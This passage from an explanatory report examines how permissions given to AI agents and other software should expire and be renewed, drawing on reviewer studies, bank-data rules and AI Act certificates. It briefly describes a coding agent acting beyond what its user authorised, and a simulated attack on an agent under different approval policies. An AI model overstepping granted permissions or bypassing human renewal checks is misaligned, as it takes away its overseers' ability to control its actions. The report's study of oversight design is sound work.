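The last two columns are calculations from each group's average number of removals and average accuracy. (Baumer and colleagues describe the "reject" group as removing fewer excessive permissions than the group with no preselection, because excessive permissions made up a slightly larger share of those it kept. Its averages for removals and accuracy imply the opposite.)

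Preselecting "reject" led to more removals, both right and wrong, and the differences in accuracy between the groups could have been due to chance. One student in the "approve" group approved everything and one in the "reject" group rejected everything, so both probably did not change the preselected answers.

Students who worked slowly didn't always answer well, but those who worked very fast did badly. Six students finished within six minutes, or about two seconds per permission. They averaged 77% on the researchers' accuracy score, while a reviewer who changed nothing would have scored 87%. Students generally had a good idea of how well they had done, so a company could ask reviewers how sure they are and have someone else check the answers they doubt.

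#### Better screens and longer experience

A better screen seems to improve reviewers' speed more than their accuracy. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, concluded from interviews that a reviewer needs to know about the user, the user's job, the current access and its history. They designed a screen called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. Reviewers using AuthzMap were more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but they were more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

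Experience may make reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, they approved more of the code and wrote 28% fewer comments. They may have learned that the agents were reliable, or the code may have improved and needed fewer comments. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. The paper interprets this as a sign of habit, because reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would have kept checking as closely. It can't fully rule out justified trust. If habit is the cause, the fact that a permission has been renewed four times is weak evidence that it should be renewed again.

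### Anthropic's test with a dangerous command

Anthropic has tested how carefully people answer a coding agent's permission questions, though it had a commercial interest in the result. In August 2026 it made *auto mode* the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, software checks the agent's actions and the user answers far fewer questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents data supporting the change.

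Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission questions. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission question showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

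Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. About 17% blocked it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more questions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no files or customers of their own to lose. A developer connected to her company's live database might read more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers, if those who got through the most questions were careless from the start. But even 17% is low for people who knew they were taking part in an evaluation.

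Renewing a standing permission differs from approving a command. A developer may see dozens of commands in an afternoon and has to recognise danger in a line of text. A manager may see a particular renewal only twice a year and has to know whether a project is still running. A mistaken renewal can also last much longer. If the manager renews the invoice agent's write access for six months, the agent can make thousands of changes to the accounts in that time. The experiment therefore can't show how often managers renew permissions wrongly, but it is a good reason not to send them 50 requests in a row.

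People seem to engage more with larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Part of the difference is that a plan gives people more to disagree with. A user may reject one just because she prefers another method, but she must have read at least some of it to know that.

### What Google users remembered and wanted

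Individuals forget permissions too, even though they don't hand them over to a successor. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 432 people about third-party apps they had connected to their Google accounts. Of these, 214 returned for a second survey and installed a browser extension that read the actual list of connected apps.

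In the first survey, 52% remembered giving at least one such application access to their account data. Of those who said they hadn't or weren't sure, 95 took the second survey, and 52 of them had in fact given access.

In the second survey, 143 people had at least one of these applications. Each saw up to three from their own account: the oldest, the newest and one chosen at random. A third didn't remember authorising at least one of them, and almost half hadn't known that at least one could use their account data. People remembered their oldest application at least as often as their newest, probably because the applications they had kept longest included ones they used every week.

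The connections had lasted 285 days on average, and the longest almost seven years. Some people had deleted an application from their phone and assumed that this ended its access. Around 80% rarely or never checked their list of connected applications. After seeing it, 43% of those with connected applications wanted to remove at least one. People were much more likely to want to keep an application they had used in the past month, but Google's page didn't show when an application was last used.

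Balash and colleagues also asked how often people would like to hear about these permissions:

| Question | Once a month | Once a year |
|---|---|---|
| How often should Google remind you to check the list? | 55% | 37% |
| If Google required you to reapprove applications, how often? | 29% | 59% |

People in the survey wanted reminders more often than renewals, perhaps because they can ignore a reminder. 53% also agreed that an application should ask for approval each time it uses their account. They would probably soon tire of this if a calendar asked every time it checked for changes, which could be every few minutes. They had just spent several minutes looking at a list of forgotten permissions, so the survey may overstate how much they would welcome the extra questions in ordinary life.

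Balash and colleagues suggest yearly renewal, which would be less disruptive than more frequent renewals, or automatic expiry for applications that people no longer use. They add that Facebook began periodically ending applications' access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz collected data on millions of people.

### Fewer questions

Asking people less often helps only if the remaining questions cover the actions that could do serious harm. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explores this in an October simulation of attacks on an agent. A simulated person supervises the agent through a ten-task session, and each question makes the person more likely to say yes to the next.

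When the agent never asked for approval, 62% of the attacks succeeded. When it asked about every action, 35% still succeeded because the simulated person grew tired. When it asked only about amounts of money and new payees, 31% succeeded. Of that 31%, 25 percentage points came from actions the agent could now take without asking, and six came from actions that still needed approval.

Kodathala and colleagues assumed a rate at which the person would tire and used no data from real people. The ranking of the three policies changes under other assumptions, so the small gap between 31% and 35% is no reason to prefer one policy. The simulation is more useful for showing that asking selectively exchanges one kind of failure for another, because a company that stops asking about minor permissions has to judge correctly which ones are minor.

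Asking fewer questions also leaves more time for each. If a manager spent eight seconds on each of 240 permissions, as the students did, the review would take 32 minutes. If 220 of the permissions were minor and the company handled them another way, the manager could spend more than a minute and a half on each of the other 20 in the same 32 minutes.

### A renewal request for the invoice agent

The extra time is useful only if the request contains something worth reading. Wang and colleagues compared 21 agent systems and found that the most common type of approval question, a single line showing only the command, is also among the least informative. Zhong and colleagues found that 31 of their 290 reports of damaged or exposed files involved questions that displayed a command but not its effects. A renewal request that shows only the name of a permission has the same fault.

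Suppose the invoice agent's write access has an end date of 31 August. On 17 August, the manager's successor receives this request:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permission | Write to the accounting system, to mark invoices as paid |
| Purpose | Clear the payment backlog, 1 March to 31 May |
| State of the work | No unmatched payments in the backlog since the end of May |
| Last use | 29 May |
| Owner | The project manager until June, now the successor |
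| Changes since 1 March | The supplier replaced the agent's model on 10 April |
| Earlier renewals | None |
| If the permission ends | The agent can't mark invoices. Finance staff have done this by hand since June. IT can restore the access within minutes until 31 January |
| If it continues | The agent can mark any invoice as paid until 28 February |
| If nobody answers | The permission ends on 31 August |
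| Decision and reason | Let it end, because the backlog is gone |

The successor can decide in a minute, although she never worked on the project. Software can fill in most of the entries, but it can't reconstruct the purpose afterwards, so someone has to write it down on 1 March, specifically enough that a stranger can later tell whether it still applies. "Clear the payment backlog" is specific enough because the backlog can run out, while "Finance automation" would still look current ten years later. A clear purpose also helps when the date of last use is misleading, as it is for the agent's mailbox access and for programs that run once a year.

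Reviewers worry most about the entry describing what would happen if the permission ended. The person who requests a permission usually knows best what would stop without it, so the company should ask them about this at the start as well. If nobody knows, the successor can let the permission end while IT keeps the settings, and see if anything breaks. That is a poor way to find out about critical work such as payroll, so in those cases IT should telephone the owner and a second person before the expiry date.

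A permission should lapse when nobody answers, but "reject" doesn't have to be preselected on the screen. In the student experiment, preselecting it led some people to remove permissions that were still needed. The successor could instead see two unselected buttons and a note that the permission will end unless she chooses to keep it.

Requiring a written reason for each renewal can fail too. Baumer and colleagues interviewed a specialist who had once required a note for each permission, and "one user just put question marks for every note". A question is harder to evade if software can check the answer. For example, managers could be required to name the open project that needs the permission, and software could check their answer against the project tracker. A manager could still name the wrong project, but that takes more effort than typing a question mark and leaves a false statement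 for auditors to find.

### When the owner leaves

The request reaches the successor only if the company has made her the new owner. Suppose each employee has a 20% chance of leaving or changing jobs in any year. After three years, the chance that a permission's original owner is still in place is 0.8³, or about 51%. If each permission has two owners whose moves are unrelated, the chance that at least one is still there is

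1 − (1 − 0.512)² ≈ 76%.

A second owner helps, though each may assume the other is dealing with the renewal requests. Making a whole team the owner has the same problem on a larger scale. A simple solution is to name one person and record a position, such as head of finance, whose holder receives the requests if that person has left.

Automatically transferring permissions to an owner's successor keeps the list of owners complete, but nobody has necessarily decided to keep the permissions. A manager who takes over a department might inherit 60 of them on her first day, along with everything else she has to learn, and would probably renew them all.

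The departing manager can sort these permissions more easily than a successor can. At the wholesaler, the project manager could have ended the invoice agent's access in June faster than the successor could find out in September what the agent was for. A company could therefore make a list of such permissions part of every handover, just as it asks people to return their laptops.

People will sometimes skip this step or leave without notice, so the personnel department's record of the move could also trigger an earlier expiry date for every permission the person owned. If the manager moved on 10 June, each permission would end on 10 July unless the new owner accepted it before then. This rule would have ended all three of the invoice agent's grants, provided it also covered the remembered approval.

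Thirty days may be too short if the position stays empty for several months. The head of the department could then extend the permissions that ongoing work depends on, until the successor arrives. These extensions should be short, because the department head may know little about the work.

### Renewals that software can decide

For minor permissions, the company may not need a person's decision at every renewal. The agent that copies the wholesaler's public price list to an internal page is an example. Software could renew its permission if all of these conditions hold:

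- the agent can only do things that are harmless or easy to undo
- somebody still opens the page
- the owner still works in the same department
- neither the agent nor its list of permitted actions has changed since the last renewal

If any condition fails, the owner gets a request, and the permission ends unless the owner renews it. Suppose 200 of a company's 240 permissions are minor and 30 of those fail a condition. People then make 70 decisions instead of 240.

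Earlier approvals shouldn't be among the conditions for renewal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an early version on 52 real cases in which the coding agent had gone further than the user had authorised. The software let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent for the new action. Renewal software that counted last year's approval as a reason for this year's could make the same mistake, and each wrong renewal would make the next one look better supported.

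The conditions also depend on someone classifying the permission correctly. The check for changes partly protects against mistakes, since it would have sent Google's map keys to a person for review once the keys started working for Gemini.

### Testing the reviewers

The renewal rate alone doesn't show whether people are making real decisions, so a company can plant some requests for which it knows the right answer, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. IT could create 20 dummy permissions over a year, each for a project that has clearly ended, and mix their renewal requests with the real ones. The dummies should give no access, so renewing one does no harm.

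If reviewers refuse only three of the 20, the true refusal rate is very probably below 40%, and the company knows that its expiry dates have little effect. If they refuse 18, the result is encouraging but less conclusive, because with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere between about 68% and 99%.

The company also has to check how often reviewers refuse permissions that programs still need, since a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score on the dummy requests. It can do this by counting the real permissions IT has to restore after a refusal. Staff should know in advance that some requests are tests, but not which ones. Some of them may then read more carefully all year, so the score may be better than it would have been before the tests began.

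## Expiry dates on approvals in regulated sectors

Most organisations choose their own expiry dates, but in a few sectors a law or a regulator sets them. The best evidence on the drawbacks of expiry comes from access to bank data, where customers across Europe had to renew the same kind of permission every 90 days until the UK and the EU changed the rule in different ways.

### Bank data: renewal every 90 days

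A budgeting app or an online accounting program can read a customer's bank account if the customer agrees. EU law calls the company that provides such software an *account information service provider*. If the wholesaler's accounting program fetched the wholesaler's bank balance every night, the program's maker would be one of these providers.

The EU's 2015 payments directive requires *strong customer authentication* whenever somebody looks at an account online, even through a third-party provider. The customer must prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. A program that fetches data at night could not work under this rule, because the customer would not be awake to authenticate.

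The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the detailed rules, therefore created an exemption. The EBA's *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) explains that a bank could skip the check if the provider saw only the balance and recent transactions and the customer had passed the check at the first access and at least every 90 days since. The rule applied from 14 September 2019. If the customer didn't log in again by day 90, the bank refused the provider's next request.

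The renewal checked the customer's identity but not whether she still wanted the service. Even so, it worked as an expiry date for the provider's access, because the provider stopped receiving data if she did nothing. This protected people who had lost interest in an app without withdrawing their consent, like some of the Google users whom Balash and colleagues surveyed.

Banks didn't have to use the exemption. Some asked for a login every 90 days, some more often, and some at every access. Customers with several banks had to log in to each one separately, usually on different days. Someone with accounts at four banks would have had to log in at least 16 times a year to keep one budgeting app up to date.

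#### How many customers the providers lost

Three trade associations of providers gave the EBA their estimates of the share of customers who dropped out at each 90-day renewal. One put the loss at up to 50%, another at 20% to 40%, and the third at 13% to 65%, depending on the type of business. The third association reported a loss of nearly 100% where a bank asked for a login at every access.

These losses add up quickly. If a provider loses the same share r of its remaining customers at each renewal and none return, the share left after n renewals is (1 − r)ⁿ.

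| Loss at each renewal | Left after a year of 90-day renewals | Left after a year of 180-day renewals | Left after one yearly renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 57% | 76% | 87% |
| 20% | 41% | 64% | 80% |
| 40% | 13% | 36% | 60% |
| 65% | 2% | 12% | 35% |

The real losses over a year were probably smaller, since the least interested customers tend to leave at the first renewal and some of those who leave come back. The estimates also come from an industry that wanted the rule changed. Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement* reports that the UK's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also cited a range of 20% to 40% from one trade association, so the two regulators may have relied on the same estimate.

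Several respondents told the EBA that providers were losing customers who no longer wanted their services. In those cases, the expiry date worked as intended. The figures for total losses don't show how many losses were of this kind, because customers who missed the message also fail to log in.

The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90-day reauthentication*, an industry opinion piece, suggests that about 33 of every 100 customers drop out for good at 90-day reauthentication. Of the other 67, only 40%, or about 27 people, log in on day 90. The remaining 40 reconnect later and have to set up the service again.

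On these figures, 73 customers in 100 lose their connection on day 90, and 40 of the 73 come back. At least 55% of the interruptions therefore affected people who still wanted the service. The true share is probably higher, since some of the 33 who never returned may have given up because of the effort. The consultancy Curinos reports a similar view from a UK government department. Its *UK regulator set to remove disruptive authentication requirements* quotes the department as saying that the rule "appears to cause attrition even among engaged consumers".

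Managers can renew a permission with a click, so they renew permissions that nobody needs. A bank customer has to find her password and her phone, perhaps for several banks. The extra effort makes customers less likely to renew by reflex, but also less likely to renew permissions they want to keep.

There is less evidence on the benefits. FDATA, a trade association, claimed in its *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper* that repeated logins did almost nothing for banks' security. The EBA expected an "insignificant increase in risk of fraud" from doubling the period to 180 days, but its cost-benefit table contains no fraud figures. The EBA's advisory group, which represents banks and their customers, thought the case for a change lacked concrete evidence.

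#### The UK asks a different question

In November 2021 the FCA separated proof of identity from the customer's continuing consent. An exemption in force from 26 March 2022 lets a bank stop asking for a login every 90 days when a provider reads the account. Instead, the provider must ask the customer every 90 days whether she still consents. The FCA's *PS21/19* (2021) gave providers four months from 26 March to start asking.

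The customer can answer the consent request in the provider's own app. Yapily, which connects providers to banks, explains in *UK data consent changes* that consent must be explicit, but the customer can give it by ticking a box, without logging in to their bank.

The new question is better because it is about whether the customer still wants the service. It is also easier to answer without thinking, and the company asking it usually hopes the customer will say yes.

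The change also made the provider, rather than the bank, responsible for applying the end date. Under the old rule, the bank refused requests after day 90. Yapily's *Everything you need to know about 90-day reauthentication changes* explains that banks now have to issue long-lived tokens with no expiry date. If the customer doesn't reconfirm, the provider has to stop reading the account, but its token may still work. The provider could therefore continue because of a software fault or a decision to ignore the rule. Providers are regulated and the FCA can punish them, but only after a breach has happened.

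The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, had recommended extending the period to six months or a year instead of removing the bank's check. It accepted that logging in to every bank every 90 days might be too much for many people. But it valued the lapse in access as protection for inactive customers and those less confident online. It also wanted banks to remind customers every 90 days who was reading their data and how to stop it. A reminder from the bank would reach a customer who had deleted the provider's app.

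UK banks can choose whether to use the exemption, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *SCA-RTS*. The FCA strongly encouraged them to use it and kept open the possibility of making it compulsory.

#### The EU doubles the period

The EBA kept the login but changed how often customers need it. After a consultation that drew 1,278 responses, it proposed a period of 180 days and ended banks' choice over whether to skip the check between renewals. Banks must now skip it when a provider asks for the permitted data. The rule has applied since 25 July 2023, according to FIN's *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022).

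Some respondents wanted to keep renewal every 90 days because of the risk of fraud, while others wanted yearly renewal or none. The EBA replied that it couldn't abolish renewal, because the directive itself requires strong authentication and only a new law could change that.

The EU rule sets a fixed date for the next login, but a bank can ask for one earlier if it has objective reasons to suspect unauthorised access. It has to record those reasons and justify them to its regulator on request, which makes it harder for banks to use security as an excuse for obstructing competitors.

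When the rule changed, the EBA also allowed banks to let customers who had recently logged in finish their 90 days. Requiring every customer to log in again on the day the rule took effect would have confused people who had just renewed, and some would have lost connections they wanted.

In the lifetime formula for fixed end dates, the best lifetime grows with the square root of the average time customers spend on each renewal. Suppose a login takes one minute, and 40 customers in 100 also spend ten minutes setting up the service again. The average renewal then takes 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 minutes. If 90 days was the right lifetime when counting only the login, the right lifetime with the interruptions included is 90 × √5, or about 200 days. The minutes are invented, and the calculation leaves out customers who never return, but it shows that failed renewals can matter more than the time people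 spend on successful ones.

#### A natural experiment

From March 2022 to July 2023, UK banks could drop the repeated login while the EU still had its 90-day rule. This was a *natural experiment*, in which a change in the law separates two otherwise similar groups. A provider with customers in both places could have compared how many it kept in each. Within the UK, it could also have compared customers of banks that dropped the login with customers of banks that didn't. If customers who only had to tick a box stayed far more often, most of the earlier losses came from the effort of logging in.

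The regulators decided before such a comparison was possible, and the growth of the UK market is a poor substitute for one. In April 2026 the FCA put the number of people using these connections at about 17 million, nearly one in three UK adults. That number includes people who use them to make payments, and such payments were growing quickly for other reasons.

UK law may soon change again. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) confirms a plan to revoke the regulations on strong authentication so that the FCA can write more flexible rules. The Treasury also asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for AI agents that make payments. According to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), the FCA announced plans in October for a framework that would cover the authority people delegate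 to such agents. An agent that can log in for its user would defeat the purpose of a renewal that only a person is supposed to complete.

#### The American one-year limit

In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted a rule under which a company could collect a customer's bank data for at most one year before it needed a new authorisation. Without one, it would have to stop collecting. It would also have to stop using or keeping the data it already had, unless it still reasonably needed them for the service the customer had requested.

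That last duty addresses a weakness of most expiry dates, which block future access but leave existing copies in place. Even if a company lost 40% of its customers at each renewal, it would still have 60% of them after a year with annual renewals, compared with 13% with 90-day renewals.

Banks challenged the rule in court, and the CFPB decided to reconsider it. In October 2025, before companies had to comply, a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing the rule during the reconsideration. There was therefore no evidence yet of how many customers would renew under the one-year limit.

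### Government computer systems

Before a US federal agency may run a computer system, a senior official has to accept the risk in writing. This decision, called an *authorization to operate*, covers the system as a whole, like the approval the wholesaler's head of IT gave the invoice agent.

The usual three-year term comes from Circular A-130, the US government's general policy on information systems. The 2000 edition required agencies to reauthorise each system at least every three years and before any significant change. For a renewal, the agency updates its description of the system, tests the security controls and lists the remaining weaknesses. An official then decides whether the system may continue operating.

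Critics of fixed-term approvals point out that a system can change every week, so by the third year the test results may describe a version that no longer exists. Renewal work also comes in bursts, with months of paperwork before each deadline and less attention in between.

*Continuous monitoring* spreads the checks over time. Software might check every day for missing security updates, while people test other controls every few months. The 2016 edition of the circular allows agencies with a mature monitoring programme to replace the three-year renewal with an ongoing authorization. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then lets them drop the end date. The official still receives reports and can withdraw the approval at any time.

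Monitoring finds technical faults sooner than periodic renewal does, but without an end date the system keeps running until somebody stops it. Monitoring software can detect a missing update much more easily than a system nobody needs any more. An official who receives a reassuring report every month may also never make another real decision about the approval. An agency could use both, monitoring the technical controls and requiring a short renewal every few years that asks only whether the system still has a purpose and an owner.

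One weakness of a fixed expiry date is that agencies don't always obey it. In 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, found that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorization that year were running without valid authorization, and recommended that OPM consider shutting them down. Instead, in April 2015, OPM's chief information officer extended the expired authorizations, along with others due to expire by the end of the 2016 fiscal year.

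A few months later, OPM disclosed the theft of background-check records on 21.5 million people. The missed renewals may not have contributed to the theft, since a system with valid paperwork can also be insecure. But no software checked whether the approvals had expired, so the systems kept all their permissions. Shutting them down would have stopped work that the agency needed. One memo could then renew many approvals together, without anyone reassessing the systems.

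### Trading algorithms

Regulators of automated trading require reviews at fixed intervals, but a missed review doesn't switch anything off.

Article 9 of EU Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to assess and validate its trading algorithms, approval procedures and emergency plans every year. The firm's risk managers write a report, its internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix the faults it found. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to review their risk controls at least once a year. The chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

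If a firm skips the review, it breaks the law and may have to pay a fine, but its algorithms can go on trading. An automatic stop could be dangerous because a firm often holds shares it plans to sell within minutes. If its software stopped at midnight because a report was late, the firm might be unable to sell them when prices fell the next morning.

A yearly review is also too slow to catch a fault like the one at Knight Capital, which did its damage in 45 minutes even though the American rule was already in force. The EU regulation therefore has separate rules for changes and emergencies. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update before the firm uses it, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

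The annual review can still find things that these rules miss, such as a function that nobody has used for years. A reviewer might have found Knight's Power Peg code at any time after 2003, but only by asking what every part of the program was for, including the parts no longer in use.

### Certificates for AI products

The EU's AI Act puts end dates on some approvals of AI systems. Article 44 covers certificates from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that tests products under EU law. A certificate lasts at most five years if the AI belongs to a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device, and at most four years for the other uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as remote identification of people by their faces. The maker can apply for extensions up to the same limits, but the notified body must reassess the system each time.

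The four-year limit doesn't affect most of the high-risk uses on the Act's own list, including recruitment and credit scoring. For these, the maker checks its own system without a notified body, so there is no certificate to expire. The invoice agent wouldn't need a certificate either, since matching payments to invoices isn't on the list.

There is no experience with renewals yet. A law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the EU AI Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A four-year certificate issued on the earlier date could last until December 2031.

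Four years is a long time for software whose supplier may replace the model several times a year. The Act deals with this mainly through a separate rule in Article 43, which requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, even if the certificate hasn't expired. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the maker planned them and described them in the documents for the first assessment. This resembles the transition envelope that Zhang and Zhang propose for agents, in which a person decides beforehand which changes leave an approval valid.

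It also gives makers a reason to describe the planned changes as broadly as the notified body will accept. If a maker could list "model updates" without further limits, the approval might cover a model that nobody has tested. The notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate, but only after it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements. Nothing in Article 44 makes a product stop working when its certificate runs out, so a hospital could still be using the software the next day.

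#### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah has tried a much shorter approval. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for people with chronic illnesses, without a doctor deciding on each one. Normal licensing law doesn't allow this, so Doctronic needed a temporary agreement with the state.

The 2024 Utah law behind such agreements limits them to twelve months, with one possible twelve-month extension. When an agreement ends, the ordinary law applies again. A company that wants to continue therefore has to persuade lawmakers or regulators, and the state can stop the trial without proving that the system is dangerous. The limit on extensions prevents a trial from becoming permanent through repeated renewals.

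The trial ties the system's freedom to a number of cases as well as a date. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may handle that class alone. By the same calculation as for the invoice agent's test, 250 renewals without a serious mistake could still mean an error rate of up to about 1.2%, so the doctors' review can't replace later checks. If the company replaced the model after that review, the count would need to start again.

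### When the system changes before the date

The invoice agent's supplier replaced its model on 10 April, less than six weeks after the project began. None of these rules would apply to the agent, but the change is a useful test of what each would require for a similar system.

| Rule | Longest interval | If nobody renews or reviews | If the supplier replaces the model early |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bank data | 180 days | The bank refuses the provider's requests | Nothing, unless the bank has reason to suspect unauthorised access |
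| UK bank data | 90 days | The provider has to stop by itself | Nothing, if the service stays the same |
| US authorization to operate | Three years by custom, or no end date with continuous monitoring | The approval lapses, but the system may keep running | A new authorization, if the change is significant |
| EU trading algorithms | One year | The firm breaks the rule, but trading continues | A designated person authorises the update, if it is substantial |
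| US market access | One year | The broker breaks the rule, but trading continues | No separate approval under the review duty, although the controls must remain effective |
| EU AI certificates | Four or five years | The certificate lapses, but copies in use keep working | A new assessment, if the change is substantial and the maker didn't plan for it |

The bank-data rules have the shortest intervals and mostly don't cover changes in the provider's software. This is reasonable as long as the provider can only read a balance and recent transactions, because a new model gets no more access than the old one. It would be much less reasonable for an agent that can also make payments.

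The three-year and four-year terms depend almost entirely on someone recognising that a change is significant. The first person to judge this usually works for the agency or company that made the change, and calling it significant means months of extra work. A regulator could make the judgment less open to dispute by listing some changes that always count as significant, such as a new model, a new tool or access to a new kind of data.
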